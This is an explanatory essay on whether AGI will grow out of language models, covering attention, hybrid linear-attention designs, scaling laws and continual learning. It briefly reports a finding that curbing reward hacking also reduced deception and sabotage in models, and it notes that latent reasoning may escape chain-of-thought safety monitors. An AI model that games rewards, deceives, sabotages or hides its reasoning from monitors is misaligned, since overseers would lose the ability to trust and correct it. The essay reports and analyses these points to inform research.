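# Whether AGI will be built on language models, and what the answer means for aligning them

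## What would count as replacing language models?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that first learns to predict text, sometimes along with other data, and then learns to follow instructions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs, and nearly all practical research on AI alignment studies them. Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. Much of that research is meant to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at the level of a skilled human.

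Some researchers expect AGI to develop from language models. Others expect a different kind of system to overtake language models first, in which case much of alignment research may not apply to AGI. How much would still apply depends on the kind of system, and "another architecture" can mean anything from a new layer inside a language model to a system that never learned from text.

Definitions of AGI also vary. The Information, a technology news site, describes it as an AI system as smart as a person. It also reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, expects that in 5 to 20 years an AI will be able to learn new knowledge as well as a person can. A model that stops learning when it is released might be as smart as a person on most tests but still lack the ability to learn that Sutskever describes.

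### From text to a working system

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Most current models are based on the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Its layers alternate between two kinds.

Attention layers move information between positions in the text. Each position has a query vector q, and it and every earlier position i have a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ. The layer scores each of these positions by q·kᵢ/√d, where d is the length of the vectors, converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and adds up the weighted values. It can therefore move information directly from a name to a pronoun a thousand words later. Feed-forward layers then process each position separately. Many recent models use a mixture of experts,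 in which each feed-forward layer contains numerous "experts" but only a few of them process any given token.

Direct access to all of the text takes a lot of computation and memory. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, and that the store of keys and values grows with every token. Many proposals to change the transformer aim to reduce these demands.

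Training comes in stages, which NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes in unusual detail. This technical report covers an open model with 550 billion parameters, or weights, which are the adjustable numbers in the network. During pretraining, the model processed 20 trillion tokens of text. At each point it assigned probabilities to what came next, and the training procedure adjusted the weights to make the text that actually followed more probable. Filtered and synthetic web pages made up about 49% of the first 15 trillion tokens and about 38% of the remaining 5 trillion. The rest included code, mathematics, Wikipedia, academic papers and legal texts.

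NVIDIA then fine-tuned the model on examples of good responses, which teaches a text predictor to act as an assistant. Next, it used reinforcement learning (RL), trial-and-error training that makes rewarded actions more likely. The tasks covered reasoning, coding, tool use, safety and chat. In parallel, NVIDIA trained more than ten specialist models, then used them in the last step as teachers for the general model.

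After release the weights normally stay fixed. Developers wrap the model in software that lets it search the web, run code and keep notes in files it can reread later. Many models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. The surrounding software can change a great deal while the network stays the same, which makes it hard to say what "the system" is.

### Why it matters to people choosing research

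In November 2025 Anthropic reported that steps against reward hacking (earning reward by gaming the task instead of doing it) also reduced deception and sabotage in language models. Vie McCoy of OpenAI saw this as a serious reason to think alignment is solvable. The essay *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* (2025) welcomes the finding but is more cautious about extending it from language models to AI in general.

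The same uncertainty can change which research looks worth doing at all. *When capabilities work is the safe bet*, a post on the forum LessWrong, works through the case with made-up probabilities. Let p be the chance that the first superintelligence is LLM-based, r the chance of catastrophe if it is, and s the chance of catastrophe if it is not. The total risk is then

p·r + (1 − p)·s.

Safety research on language models lowers r. Making language models more capable raises p, which changes the total risk in proportion to r − s. If language models are unusually easy to align, so that r is well below s, making them more capable than their rivals reduces the total risk. In the post's example, a brilliant researcher removes one percentage point of risk through safety work on LLMs and almost three points more through capabilities work.

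That is a surprising recommendation to derive from one line of algebra, and it holds only if r is well below s, which is disputed. It also depends on p, which nobody can estimate without first deciding which systems count as LLM-based.

### Five degrees of change

**A scaled-up transformer.** K2-Horizon, an open model from September 2026, has 375 billion parameters and still uses full attention in every layer. If AGI came from a larger version of K2-Horizon, hardly anyone would say that language models had been replaced.

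**Some models change the mechanism but keep the same pretraining.** Nemotron 3 Ultra is a hybrid, meaning that it mixes mechanisms. It keeps some attention layers and adds Mamba layers, which carry forward a fixed-size running summary of the text instead of looking back at each token. It was trained on much the same data, and in much the same way, as any other language model.

A language model might learn continually or reason latently. Continual learning means lasting learning from experience after deployment. It would make a safety test on release day less valuable, because the system in use six months later would no longer be quite the one the testers examined. Latent reasoning means intermediate reasoning that stays in the network's internal numbers and never appears as text.

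A partial example of latent reasoning is already available. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) presents a "looped" transformer that runs its middle layers three times for every token. The company says this lets the model reach the right answer with fewer tokens. But Artificial Analysis, an outside benchmarking firm, reports in *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) that the model wrote about 38% more output than Qwen3.8 27B, a rival with the same overall score, while using roughly 2.8 times less computation. In this model, at least, the extra internal computation has not removed the need for long outputs.

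**A language model could be one part of a larger system.** In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, language models propose changes to computer programs, automatic evaluators run and score the results, and an evolutionary search chooses which programs to develop further. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, says that AGI will probably require one or two more breakthroughs but that large foundation models (big networks with broad pretraining, including LLMs) will be a key component. His remarks are collected under Manifold's *Are Transformers “the last technology to do all of ML” (before AGI)?*, a question on a site where people bet play money.

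It is hard to tell whether a language model is the core of a system or only one part of it. A commenter on Manifold's *Will the first robotic AGI be developed using a transformer-like architecture?* asked what "at its core" could mean, since a system might contain several transformers and other pieces with no meaningful centre. Even an ordinary coding agent combines a language model with other software. AlphaEvolve differs in that its search procedure selects which ideas to keep.

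**A system that does not start from human text.** Meta's V-JEPA 2, also from 2025, learned from video clips with parts missing by predicting an internal description of the missing parts. It is nowhere near a general intelligence, but it shows one way a system could acquire a world model, a model of how situations change, without training on text. Yann LeCun, who championed this line of work at Meta, argues that LLMs will never reach humanlike intelligence.

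### Two definitions and one hybrid

An alignment researcher who wants to know whether today's findings will apply to future AI has good reason to define an LLM by its training. On one such definition, an LLM is any AI that developers pretrain on a large body of data about the world, including language, and then fine-tune, train with RL, or both. Throughout training, they adjust the weights by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of reducing error in many small steps. The definition doesn't require attention, so a model with a different architecture could still count as an LLM.

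Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* counts a model as a transformer if attention does most of the mixing of information between tokens. Linear attention, a variant that needs less compute, qualifies. State space layers such as Mamba do not, and neither does recurrence, in which a network carries a state forward from token to token. In hybrids, attention must account for more than half of the mixing, measured by the number of parameters in the relevant layers.

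The two definitions sort the five examples differently:

| Degree of change | Example | An LLM, by training? | A transformer, by Manifold's rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same design, larger | K2-Horizon | Yes | Yes |
| New mechanism, same pretraining | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Yes | Almost certainly not |
| Latent reasoning | Inkling 2 Mini | Yes | Yes, going by its developer's description |
| Language model as one part | AlphaEvolve | The models inside it are | Depends on the model that does most of the reasoning |
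| No human text at the start | V-JEPA 2 | No | Yes |

Nemotron 3 Ultra easily passes the training test because it was trained on 20 trillion tokens of text, then fine-tuned and trained with RL. Manifold's test requires comparing parameter counts. The dimensions NVIDIA published imply about 138 million parameters for the query, key, value and output matrices of one attention layer, and about 420 million for a standard Mamba layer. Attention would account for a majority of these parameters only if the model had more than three attention layers for every Mamba layer, and NVIDIA adopted the hybrid to reduce the resources that attention uses. The model is therefore an LLM but, by this count, not a transformer.

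A small change in a model's design could reverse that verdict. Alibaba's largest Qwen3.8 model has three Gated DeltaNet layers for each full-attention layer. Tan and colleagues discuss Gated DeltaNet as a form of linear attention, which would make Qwen3.8 a transformer under Manifold's rule. But they also say linear attention folds earlier text into a recurrent state, and recurrence is on the list of disqualifying mechanisms. The mathematics does little to settle the classification, because a Mamba-2 layer can also be written as a weighted sum over earlier inputs, much like linear attention.

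In unclear cases, Manifold relies on how developers describe their model. That wouldn't settle the question for Nemotron 3 Ultra, which NVIDIA calls a "Hybrid Mamba-Transformer". But the developer's description could decide the bet if the first AGI is closed-weight, because outsiders couldn't download it and inspect its layers. The flagship models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released in November 2026 are all closed-weight, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

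Other bets use different criteria. Manifold's *Will scaling transformers lead to a 60% score on ARC-AGI-2?*, about a test of abstract puzzles, counts only "plain" transformers. It allows chain of thought, document retrieval and image encoders, but not tree search or symbolic logic. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* mirrors a wager between the researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, which requires only that a "Transformer-like" model lead most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. One commenter asked whether hybrids would count, such as Jamba, which has about seven Mamba layers for each attention layer. A trader betting on yes replied that they should.

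Language models may be replaced gradually, without a clear date when the change happens. Each layer typically reads from a shared vector and adds its output to it, so engineers can introduce a new kind of layer beside the old ones and phase the old ones out over several releases.

"Non-transformer" and "non-LLM" are therefore different claims, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the other. Nemotron 3 Ultra is an LLM but, by a reasonable test, not a transformer. V-JEPA 2 is built from transformer layers but is not an LLM. The Manifold question that quotes Hassabis nevertheless gives JEPA, the family V-JEPA 2 belongs to, as an example of a paradigm shift that would end the dominance of transformers. Someone who bets against transformers because Mamba needs less compute holds the same position in that market as someone who bets against them because text is poor training data, but the two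 should expect quite different things for alignment.

Inkling 2 Mini counts as both an LLM and a transformer, so neither definition captures how its loops move some computation out of the readable output. A safety monitor that reads the chain of thought could work on Nemotron 3 Ultra much as it does on any other model that reasons in text. It might detect less of Inkling's computation, and it would have nothing to read from V-JEPA 2.

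## How far have leading models moved away from the original transformer?

Whether replacing attention with methods that need less compute creates a new kind of system depends on what attention does and what a model loses when it uses less of it.

### How attention finds an earlier token

Suppose a document mentions that a van is parked in bay 14, and the phrase "the van is in bay" appears 3,000 tokens later. To continue correctly, the model has to retrieve "14". An attention layer turns its scores for the earlier positions into weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of them all, which lets one high score outweigh thousands of low ones.

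If the position holding "14" scores 12 and the 3,000 others score 0, "14" receives e¹²/(e¹² + 3,000), or about 98%, of the weight. The layer retrieves a nearly exact copy of the stored value, however long ago the model read it.

Very long texts make this harder. Against a million competing positions, a score of 12 would receive only 14% of the weight, and the score would have to rise to about 18 to recover the original 98%. Tan and colleagues warn in their survey that a longer context window adds competing candidates, so it doesn't by itself ensure that a model uses distant evidence reliably.

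Attention takes a lot of computation because it compares each token with itself and every earlier token. The tenth token needs ten comparisons and the ten-thousandth needs ten thousand, so a text of n tokens needs n(n + 1)/2. That is about 50 million for 10,000 tokens and 200 million for 20,000. Each layer repeats these comparisons in several parallel units called heads.

When the model writes, the software keeps the old keys and values in a key-value cache, so that it needn't recompute them for each new token. Take a model with 60 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer, 128 numbers in each key and each value, and 2 bytes per number. Every token adds

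60 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 = 245,760 bytes,

where one factor of 2 counts keys and values and the other counts bytes. At a million tokens the cache takes up about 246 GB, and that is for a single conversation.

This example already uses grouped-query attention, which saves memory by letting several query heads share one set of keys and values. In the original transformer every query head had its own set, so a version with 64 query heads would need almost 2 TB. Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek used in its V2 model in 2024, instead stores a compressed version of each token's keys and values.

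Other methods limit which tokens a layer can use. Sliding-window attention uses only the most recent ones. Sparse attention selects a few tokens or blocks that seem relevant to the current query. All of these methods are still attention because the model looks up separate entries for separate pieces of text.

### Memories of a fixed size

Linear attention drops the list of entries. Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Attention Architectures*, derive it from ordinary attention in one step. If a product φ(q)·φ(k) replaces the exponential of the score, where φ is some fixed transformation of the vectors, the sum over earlier tokens can be rearranged so that the query stands outside it. What remains inside is a single matrix S that the model can update as it reads. With φ absorbed into the keys and queries, the rule is

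Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ, with output Sₜqₜ.

Each token adds one table of products to S, and reading from S takes one multiplication. The computation per token and the size of the memory no longer depend on the length of the text.

The weakness is that values stored under overlapping keys interfere with each other. Suppose two keys of length one have k₁·k₂ = 0.6, and the model stores v₁ under the first and v₂ under the second. A query equal to k₁ then returns v₁ + 0.6v₂. If the text later changes the value stored under k₁, for example because somebody moves the van, the matrix returns the sum of the old and new values.

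The delta rule corrects part of this. Before writing, the layer checks what the memory already returns for the current key, and it stores only the difference:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ.

The model computes βₜ, a number between 0 and 1, from the current token. With β = 1, a query for k₂ in the example returns exactly v₂, and a new bay number replaces the old one. But a query for k₁ now returns 0.64v₁ + 0.6v₂, so the correction has damaged the older entry. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an update to reduce this damage. It disturbs a stored pair only if both its key and its value overlap with the new ones.

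The gated delta rule, used in layers called Gated DeltaNet, also lets the memory fade:

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − αₜSₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ.

Here αₜ is another number between 0 and 1, and a low value erases old information. Kimi Delta Attention, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, replaces the single αₜ with a separate rate for each dimension of the key, so the layer can keep some kinds of information while discarding others.

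State space layers such as Mamba come from the mathematics of dynamical systems, but they work in a similar way:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ, with output Cₜhₜ.

The state h stores information from earlier inputs. A determines how that information fades or changes, B determines what the current input x adds to the state, and C determines what the layer reads out. In Mamba, all of these except the basic form of A depend on the current token. B acts roughly like a key and C like a query. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (Lan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a broad class of linear attention layers in much the same form, with a decay matrix acting on the old state.

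A 128 × 128 memory matrix takes up as much space as the keys and values of 64 tokens. According to Hartl and colleagues, it can exactly return up to 128 stored vectors per head, one for each dimension of its keys, provided that no key is a linear combination of the others. A model has many heads and layers, and much of what it reads isn't worth keeping word for word, but a novel or a large code repository will far exceed any such limit.

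Information is also lost through fading. If a layer keeps 99% of its state at each token, less than 0.005% of an entry remains after 1,000 tokens. To retain an entry for 100,000 tokens, the layer has to keep extremely close to 100% of its state at each token, but then it also retains everything else.

A layer with fixed memory therefore has to select what to keep before the question arrives, whereas attention still has the entry for "14" when somebody asks about the van. This is why purely linear models tend to do worse than transformers on long texts and on tasks that need exact recall, as Lan and colleagues note. Tan and colleagues cite earlier work, Zoology, in which good overall language-modelling scores hid large differences in this kind of recall.

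Hybrids keep some attention so that they can still retrieve earlier text exactly. If only one in four layers of the 60-layer model uses full attention, its cache at a million tokens falls from 246 GB to about 61 GB. The fixed-size memories in the other 45 layers need about 12 MB in total, regardless of the text's length, assuming eight 128 × 128 states per layer at 2 bytes per number.

### What open models use

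The best available count of which architectures models use is an inventory by Tan and colleagues at Alibaba, which they closed on 22 September 2026. It has 59 records of model releases from 14 families, and 58 of them disclose enough to classify. They label 26 of those as hybrids: none of the 6 from 2022 and 2023, 9 of the 25 from 2024 and 2025, and 17 of the 27 from 2026.

Their use of "hybrid" is broad, however. It includes models such as Google's Gemma 4, which alternates sliding-window attention with full attention and has no fixed-state layers at all. Sorting the 26 by the mechanisms in the survey's appendix gives a more modest picture:

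| Period | Models classified | One type of attention throughout | Several types of attention | Attention plus fixed-state layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024–2025 | 25 | 16 | 3 | 6 |
| 2026, to 22 September | 27 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

A third of the 2026 records contain linear attention or something like it, up from about a quarter in the two years before. Six of the nine are from Alibaba's own Qwen family. Tan and colleagues chose the records by judgement and didn't weight them by use, so the percentages could differ in another collection. It is still striking that none of the 58 models relies on fixed-state layers alone.

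The Qwen models show the change most clearly. The first, from 2023, used the original form of attention, and Qwen2 and Qwen3 used grouped-query attention throughout. In September 2025, Qwen3-Next switched to three Gated DeltaNet layers for each full-attention layer. Qwen3.5 kept that ratio in February 2026, and so did later releases. In the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, 16 of the 64 layers still use full attention (Batista, Vatai and Wahib, 2026, *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining*). In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, Alibaba has since replaced full attention with sparse attention in the remaining quarter of the layers.

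Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, uses the same ratio at a much larger scale, with three Kimi Delta Attention layers for each layer of latent attention. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion process any given token. Its predecessor, Kimi K2, used latent attention in every layer. K3 saves memory both by having fewer attention layers and by compressing the cache in those that remain. It also shows that fixed-state layers can work in large models, at least when combined with attention.

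MiniMax, another Chinese developer, tried the hybrid design early and then dropped it. Its Text-01 and M1 models, both from 2025, had seven layers of Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention, for every layer of full attention. M2 used full attention in every layer. M3, released in June 2026, has 3 layers of full attention and 57 of sparse attention, which reduces compute without the fixed-size memory of linear attention. DeepSeek has moved in a similar direction, from latent attention to sparse and compressed attention, but has never adopted recurrent layers.

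It is hard to infer from these choices which designs are better, because developers change their data, training and hardware at the same time as their layers. Tan and colleagues caution against crediting a model's performance to its attention mechanism. MiniMax's path does show that not every developer that tries linear attention keeps it.

The strongest open models are just as varied. Tan and colleagues looked at 11 that ranked high on Artificial Analysis's index in September 2026. Five mix attention with fixed-state layers: Kimi K3, three versions of Qwen3.8, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash. Four combine different types of attention. The other two use one type of attention throughout, sparse in GLM-5.3 and full in K2-Horizon. All 11 can look up individual earlier tokens.

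The inventory has no record for the leading closed models, GPT, Claude and Gemini, because their developers disclose too little about the layers. Open models from OpenAI and Google give a hint of what the closed ones use. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b uses full attention in 18 of its 36 layers and sliding windows in the rest, so Batista and colleagues count it as a hybrid. Google's Gemma 4 also uses sliding windows. Neither model has linear attention, but companies may well keep their best ideas out of the models they release openly.

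The survey also covers only models that generate text from left to right, one token at a time. Text diffusion models instead start from a sequence of blanks or noise and fill it in over several passes, revising many positions at once. Google DeepMind demonstrated an experimental one, Gemini Diffusion, in 2025. This approach could make generation faster because a single pass can produce many tokens, although each pass has to process a whole stretch of text. Diffusion doesn't require a particular type of layer, but the network is usually a transformer, with attention that covers later tokens as well as earlier ones, and it still learns from human text.

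### What hybrids give up

A fair test of a new layer means training two models that differ only in that layer, on the same data and for the same length of time. Such tests are expensive, so researchers usually run them on small models.

Cerruti and colleagues trained models of 350 million parameters on 15 billion tokens, comparing ordinary attention with four members of the DeltaNet family. Kimi Delta Attention combined with Muon, a newer training algorithm, gave the lowest prediction error. A model made entirely of Gated DeltaNet layers, trained with the older AdamW algorithm, processed training data fastest. Adding some attention layers generally reduced the error and slowed training.

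The training algorithm Muon produced a lower error than AdamW in every matched pair that Cerruti and colleagues tried, so researchers who changed both the layer and the algorithm could easily credit the wrong one for an improvement. Cerruti and colleagues also measured speed only in training, which gives little indication of the cost of running the finished model. K3 also has 8,000 times as many parameters as their test models.

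Hartl and colleagues ran somewhat larger tests, with 1.5 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, but they compared linear designs with one another. Their new update rule was competitive with the DeltaNet family and did especially well on long texts. They tested each design both on its own and with one sliding-window layer for every five linear layers. The mixed version keeps the memory at a fixed size but has no exact access to tokens that have left the window.

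Small tests of this kind can identify a promising mechanism, but they can't show whether a hybrid matches full attention at the scale of a leading model. At that scale, most of the evidence comes from finished products that differ in many ways besides attention.

#### A mathematical limit

Proofs provide a different kind of evidence. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which each answer determines where to look next. As an everyday example, suppose a text contains three tables, which list each employee's manager, each manager's office and each office's city. To name the city where a given employee's manager works, the model has to make the three lookups in order, in one pass through its layers, without writing anything down.

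A transformer with L + 1 full-attention layers can perform a chain of L lookups. Ye and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a hybrid with L − 1 full-attention layers can't, even with 2^(3L²) linear layers after each of them. For two lookups, this means that one full-attention layer followed by 4,096 linear layers isn't enough. The proof covers every linear layer that can be written as a recurrence, including Mamba and DeltaNet.

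The conditions are far from practice. Let H be the number of heads, d their dimension, p the number of bits per number, and n the length of the text. The theorem applies if

H·d·p ≤ n^(2^(−4L−2)).

For two lookups the exponent is 1/1024. With 8 heads of 128 dimensions and 16 bits, the left side is 16,384, and the text's length would have to be a number with more than 4,000 digits before the theorem guaranteed failure. So the result describes how the requirements grow in the limit, and it doesn't predict that a hybrid will fail on any text someone might actually give it. Ye and colleagues say that the task is theoretical and that the implications have to be confirmed in practice.

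Ye and colleagues cite a proof that a small, single-layer transformer can get around this limit and solve the same task if it is allowed to write out intermediate steps. A hybrid that keeps attention can presumably benefit from this too. Purely recurrent networks benefit less. Other work they cite shows that written reasoning makes these networks stronger, but that they remain exponentially weaker than transformers that also write out their reasoning, on certain algorithmic problems and under standard complexity assumptions.

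Sparse attention also has a limit. In another task, the model must determine, for each number in a list, whether adding it to some earlier number gives a multiple of M. One small full-attention layer can do this. For a single sparse layer that compresses the text in blocks of B tokens, Ye and colleagues prove that the required size grows in proportion to B. Block summaries lose the individual numbers, so the layer can't select the right blocks to open. Real models stack dozens of layers, so this result, too, covers only one component.

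#### Long texts are still expensive

Hybrids also give up some of the savings, because their cache, though a quarter of the size, still grows with the context. In the 60-layer example, the model would have to read 61 GB of keys and values for every token it wrote after the first million. Batista and colleagues found that, in the hybrids they studied, the few remaining full-attention layers take up most of the time at long contexts.

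They then tried to make those layers more efficient without retraining. When generating text, each modified layer read only the most recent tokens, the first 256 tokens of the text, and a limited number of 32-token pages that looked relevant to the current query. A search procedure chose the limits separately for each layer. For each of the six models, the largest of which had 397 billion parameters, at least one setting kept average accuracy on 21 long-context datasets within half a percentage point of the original. At a context length of 256,000 tokens, a small Qwen3.5 model generated text 2.2 times as fast as before.

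This suggests that a model needs few of its earlier tokens at any one moment, but not the same few each time. Batista and colleagues kept the full cache in memory, since any page might become relevant later. Their method therefore saves time but not memory, and it supports the case for exact retrieval as much as the case for attention that uses less compute. It worked less well on gpt-oss-120b, where the search left most of the full-attention layers unchanged.

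### Why attention is still there

Before 2017, the leading language models were recurrent networks, mainly long short-term memory networks (LSTMs). An LSTM's state at each token depends on its state at the previous one, so training must process a text one token at a time. A transformer can process all the positions in a training text together, which suits graphics processors because their speed comes from doing many multiplications at once.

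Newer recurrent layers have largely recovered this advantage. Their updates are simple enough to rearrange so that a processor can handle a whole chunk of text in parallel. But they compete with attention on hardware and software that developers have spent years tuning for it. Theoretical savings also appear only when a text is long enough. Hartl and colleagues cite earlier work that found linear attention faster than ordinary attention only from about 8,000 tokens. Batista and colleagues found a similar threshold with sparse attention, as all their modified models were slower than the originals on short texts.

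The computation that attention requires grows with the square of the text's length. This hardly matters for a chatbot that answers brief questions, but it matters a lot for an agent that reads a code repository and works for hours. The spread of such agents gives developers a stronger reason to change the design than they had in 2023.

Developers also stay with transformers because switching is risky. A leading training run costs so much that a developer wants to know in advance how the model will improve with more data and parameters. Developers have years of such measurements for transformers but few for models without any attention. The largest Mamba, Hyena and RWKV models in Batista and colleagues' comparison have 2.8, 1.3 and 14 billion parameters respectively, while the largest hybrid has 2.8 trillion. Some problems can also appear only in larger models. For example, Hartl and colleagues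 point to instabilities in training larger versions of xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM.

It is hard to tell how much of this gap reflects a real weakness in models without attention and how much reflects a lack of effort to develop them. Nobody has published a trillion-parameter model without attention, so nobody outside the laboratories knows how good one would be. The hybrids offer indirect evidence that the weakness is real, since their developers had a strong financial reason to remove the last attention layers but kept them.

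A developer who wants to switch doesn't have to start from nothing. Lan and colleagues convert a trained transformer into a hybrid. They first train a linear substitute for each attention layer to imitate its output. They then freeze everything and give each layer a dial α between 0 and 1, which mixes the original with the substitute:

H = α·H_full + (1 − α)·H_linear.

The method adjusts all the dials together, using long documents with passkeys hidden in them. It rewards the model for behaving like the original and penalizes it for how much full attention it uses. The layers with the highest dial settings at the end keep full attention, and further training repairs the rest. The dials have to be adjusted together because two layers may do the same job, in which case the model can lose either one but not both. Testing every combination is impractical because there are about 490 trillion ways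 to choose 16 layers out of 64.

Lan and colleagues report that their converted Qwen3 models kept strong recall and general performance, and that choosing the layers took 20 million tokens, compared with 50 billion for an earlier method. Other results are more mixed. Developers have used one conversion method, LoLCATs, on a model with 405 billion parameters. But Batista and colleagues note that its only long-context test was on an 8-billion-parameter version, which failed to find a passkey in 8,000 tokens unless it had been converted using that same task.

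Conversion makes new layers easier to adopt, and it also makes them less of a departure from the transformer. A converted model starts with a transformer's weights and learns to reproduce its outputs, so the hybrid keeps most of what the transformer learned from human text.

More ambitious changes may be on the way. On 17 June 2026 Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 transformer paper and co-lead of Google's Gemini models, said he would leave for OpenAI, according to *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to leave for rival ChatGPT’s OpenAI* in The Straits Times. He will focus on research into ways of building models, according to *Google loses Gemini co-lead as engineering VP joins OpenAI* (Chang, 2026). The article *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* in the AI newsletter Transformer says that OpenAI hired him to study new architectures, and takes this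 as a sign that the transformer's future is less secure.

The move shows that OpenAI considers architecture worth the time of one of the field's best-known researchers. It is weaker evidence that Shazeer expects to abandon attention, since his earlier architecture research helped keep the transformer in use. In 2019 he proposed letting all the query heads in a layer share a single set of keys and values, an idea that led to the grouped-query attention in many of today's models.

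## Do language models lack something that AGI needs?

Replacing some attention layers changes how a language model handles earlier text, but it does little to answer critics who think the problem lies in how these models learn. Before he left Meta in 2025, Yann LeCun predicted that making language models bigger would not be enough to reach human-level AI. Ilya Sutskever calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and he says the field is now returning to research, "just with big computers". But the publication Transformer, which quotes both men, notes that scaling still works and there is little hard evidence that it will soon stop.

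Rich Sutton and Andrew Barto described one of the central algorithms of reinforcement learning in the 1980s. Sutton's hunch, as Transformer describes it, is that intelligence comes from trying things and seeing what happens, whereas language models get most of their knowledge by copying human text. His position is harder to place because he also argued, in what he called the Bitter Lesson, that general methods with a lot of computation usually beat attempts to build in human thinking, which sounds like support for scaling language models.

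### Learning that lasts

When a user tells a chatbot her favourite colour, the information is lost at the end of the conversation unless the surrounding software saves it in a database and looks it up next time. A reader raised this example under Steven Byrnes's post *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026) and asked Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies brain-like AI, why saving and retrieving information this way shouldn't count as continual learning.

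Byrnes thinks a database only keeps track of information, while real continual learning creates knowledge, including new ways of thinking that later learning can build on. He argues that no set of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of someone who has spent 20 years becoming a world expert. He makes the same objection to longer context windows, saying that none could turn GPT-2 into GPT-5.

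Byrnes's main argument is about imitating a system that learns. A deep Q network, a 2013 system that learned Atari games by trial and error, changes its weights as it plays and improves over a very large number of steps. Suppose an engineer trains a transformer to predict every move the network makes as it learns, then freezes the transformer's weights. To keep improving as the network did, the transformer would have to reproduce the effect of a million weight changes using only its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing its input. Byrnes doubts that any practical transformer can do this. He says the only realistic way to find out where a long learning process leads is to run it.

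He accepts that a model can imitate a small amount of learning within its context, and he cites work from 2022 in which transformers reproduced a few steps of weight updates this way. He doubts that a model can do this for much longer stretches of learning. He thinks a model given a textbook on an entirely new science in its context would be unable to understand the field, criticize it and extend it. This is his opinion about a thought experiment, and a fair test would need a science that appears nowhere in the training data.

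Byrnes's argument about imitation counts against the idea that a model with frozen weights can come to learn in a lasting way by copying learners. It doesn't rule out a language model whose developers add a procedure for updating the weights, a possibility Byrnes leaves outside the scope of the post.

Some researchers are already trying this. Another reader pointed Byrnes to Doc-to-LoRA, which the company Sakana published in February 2026. It uses a separate network that reads new material and produces a small set of weight changes, in place of the thousands of training steps otherwise needed. Byrnes called the idea cool but said it didn't meet his definition. A different proposal in the same discussion is to let a model learn something in its context, train it on the result, and repeat. The known difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages older skills.

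Fixed weights limit today's products, but nobody has shown that language models must have them. Researchers have yet to demonstrate a model that keeps getting better at an unfamiliar job for months without its developers preparing new training data.

### Learning from little data

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which he describes as close to a million times as many. Nemotron 3 Ultra trained on 20 trillion, which is 100,000 times as many. By the same estimate, a context window of a million tokens holds about a month of a person's language intake.

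Making models larger would close little of this gap, if the usual scaling laws hold. DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 described a model's prediction error, or loss, as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the error that no amount of either would remove. When a developer has divided a fixed compute budget between N and D in the best way, αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. An infinitely large model would eliminate the term with N in it, so it could reach the same loss with less data. The saving would be a factor of

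(1 + β/α)^(1/β).

The study's exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, give about 8.5, which Patel rounds to 10. An infinitely large version of Nemotron would still need more than 10,000 times as much text as a person.

This calculation describes only transformers with ordinary pretraining, so it can't predict what a different training method would achieve. People also don't learn to predict internet text, so a model and a person with the same competence may have different losses.

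#### What people bring with them

Patel rejects the reply that evolution did the pretraining, because the human genome is too small to hold anything like a trained network. It holds about 3 GB, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, whereas the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. Evolution may still have found a good learning procedure and good internal rewards.

The LessWrong post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) puts more weight on what people learn before the measured training begins. Someone who learns to drive in 30 hours has already spent nearly two decades learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. A 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues shows how much such knowledge helps. They redrew a simple platform game so that players could no longer recognize ladders, enemies or keys. Hiding the main visual cues together increased the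 time people needed to finish from under 2 minutes to over 20.

The post also counts what children see, hear and feel. A 12-year-old has encountered only about 100 million words, but their sensory experience, measured in tokens, might match or exceed a leading model's training data. Patel's estimate of this sensory data is much lower, at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. He adds that people born blind or deaf are as intelligent as anyone else. Byrnes makes the same point in a reply to the post, and estimates that more than 99% of sensory data is visual. If sight supplied most of the data that makes people intelligent, being born blind should affect intelligence much more than it does.

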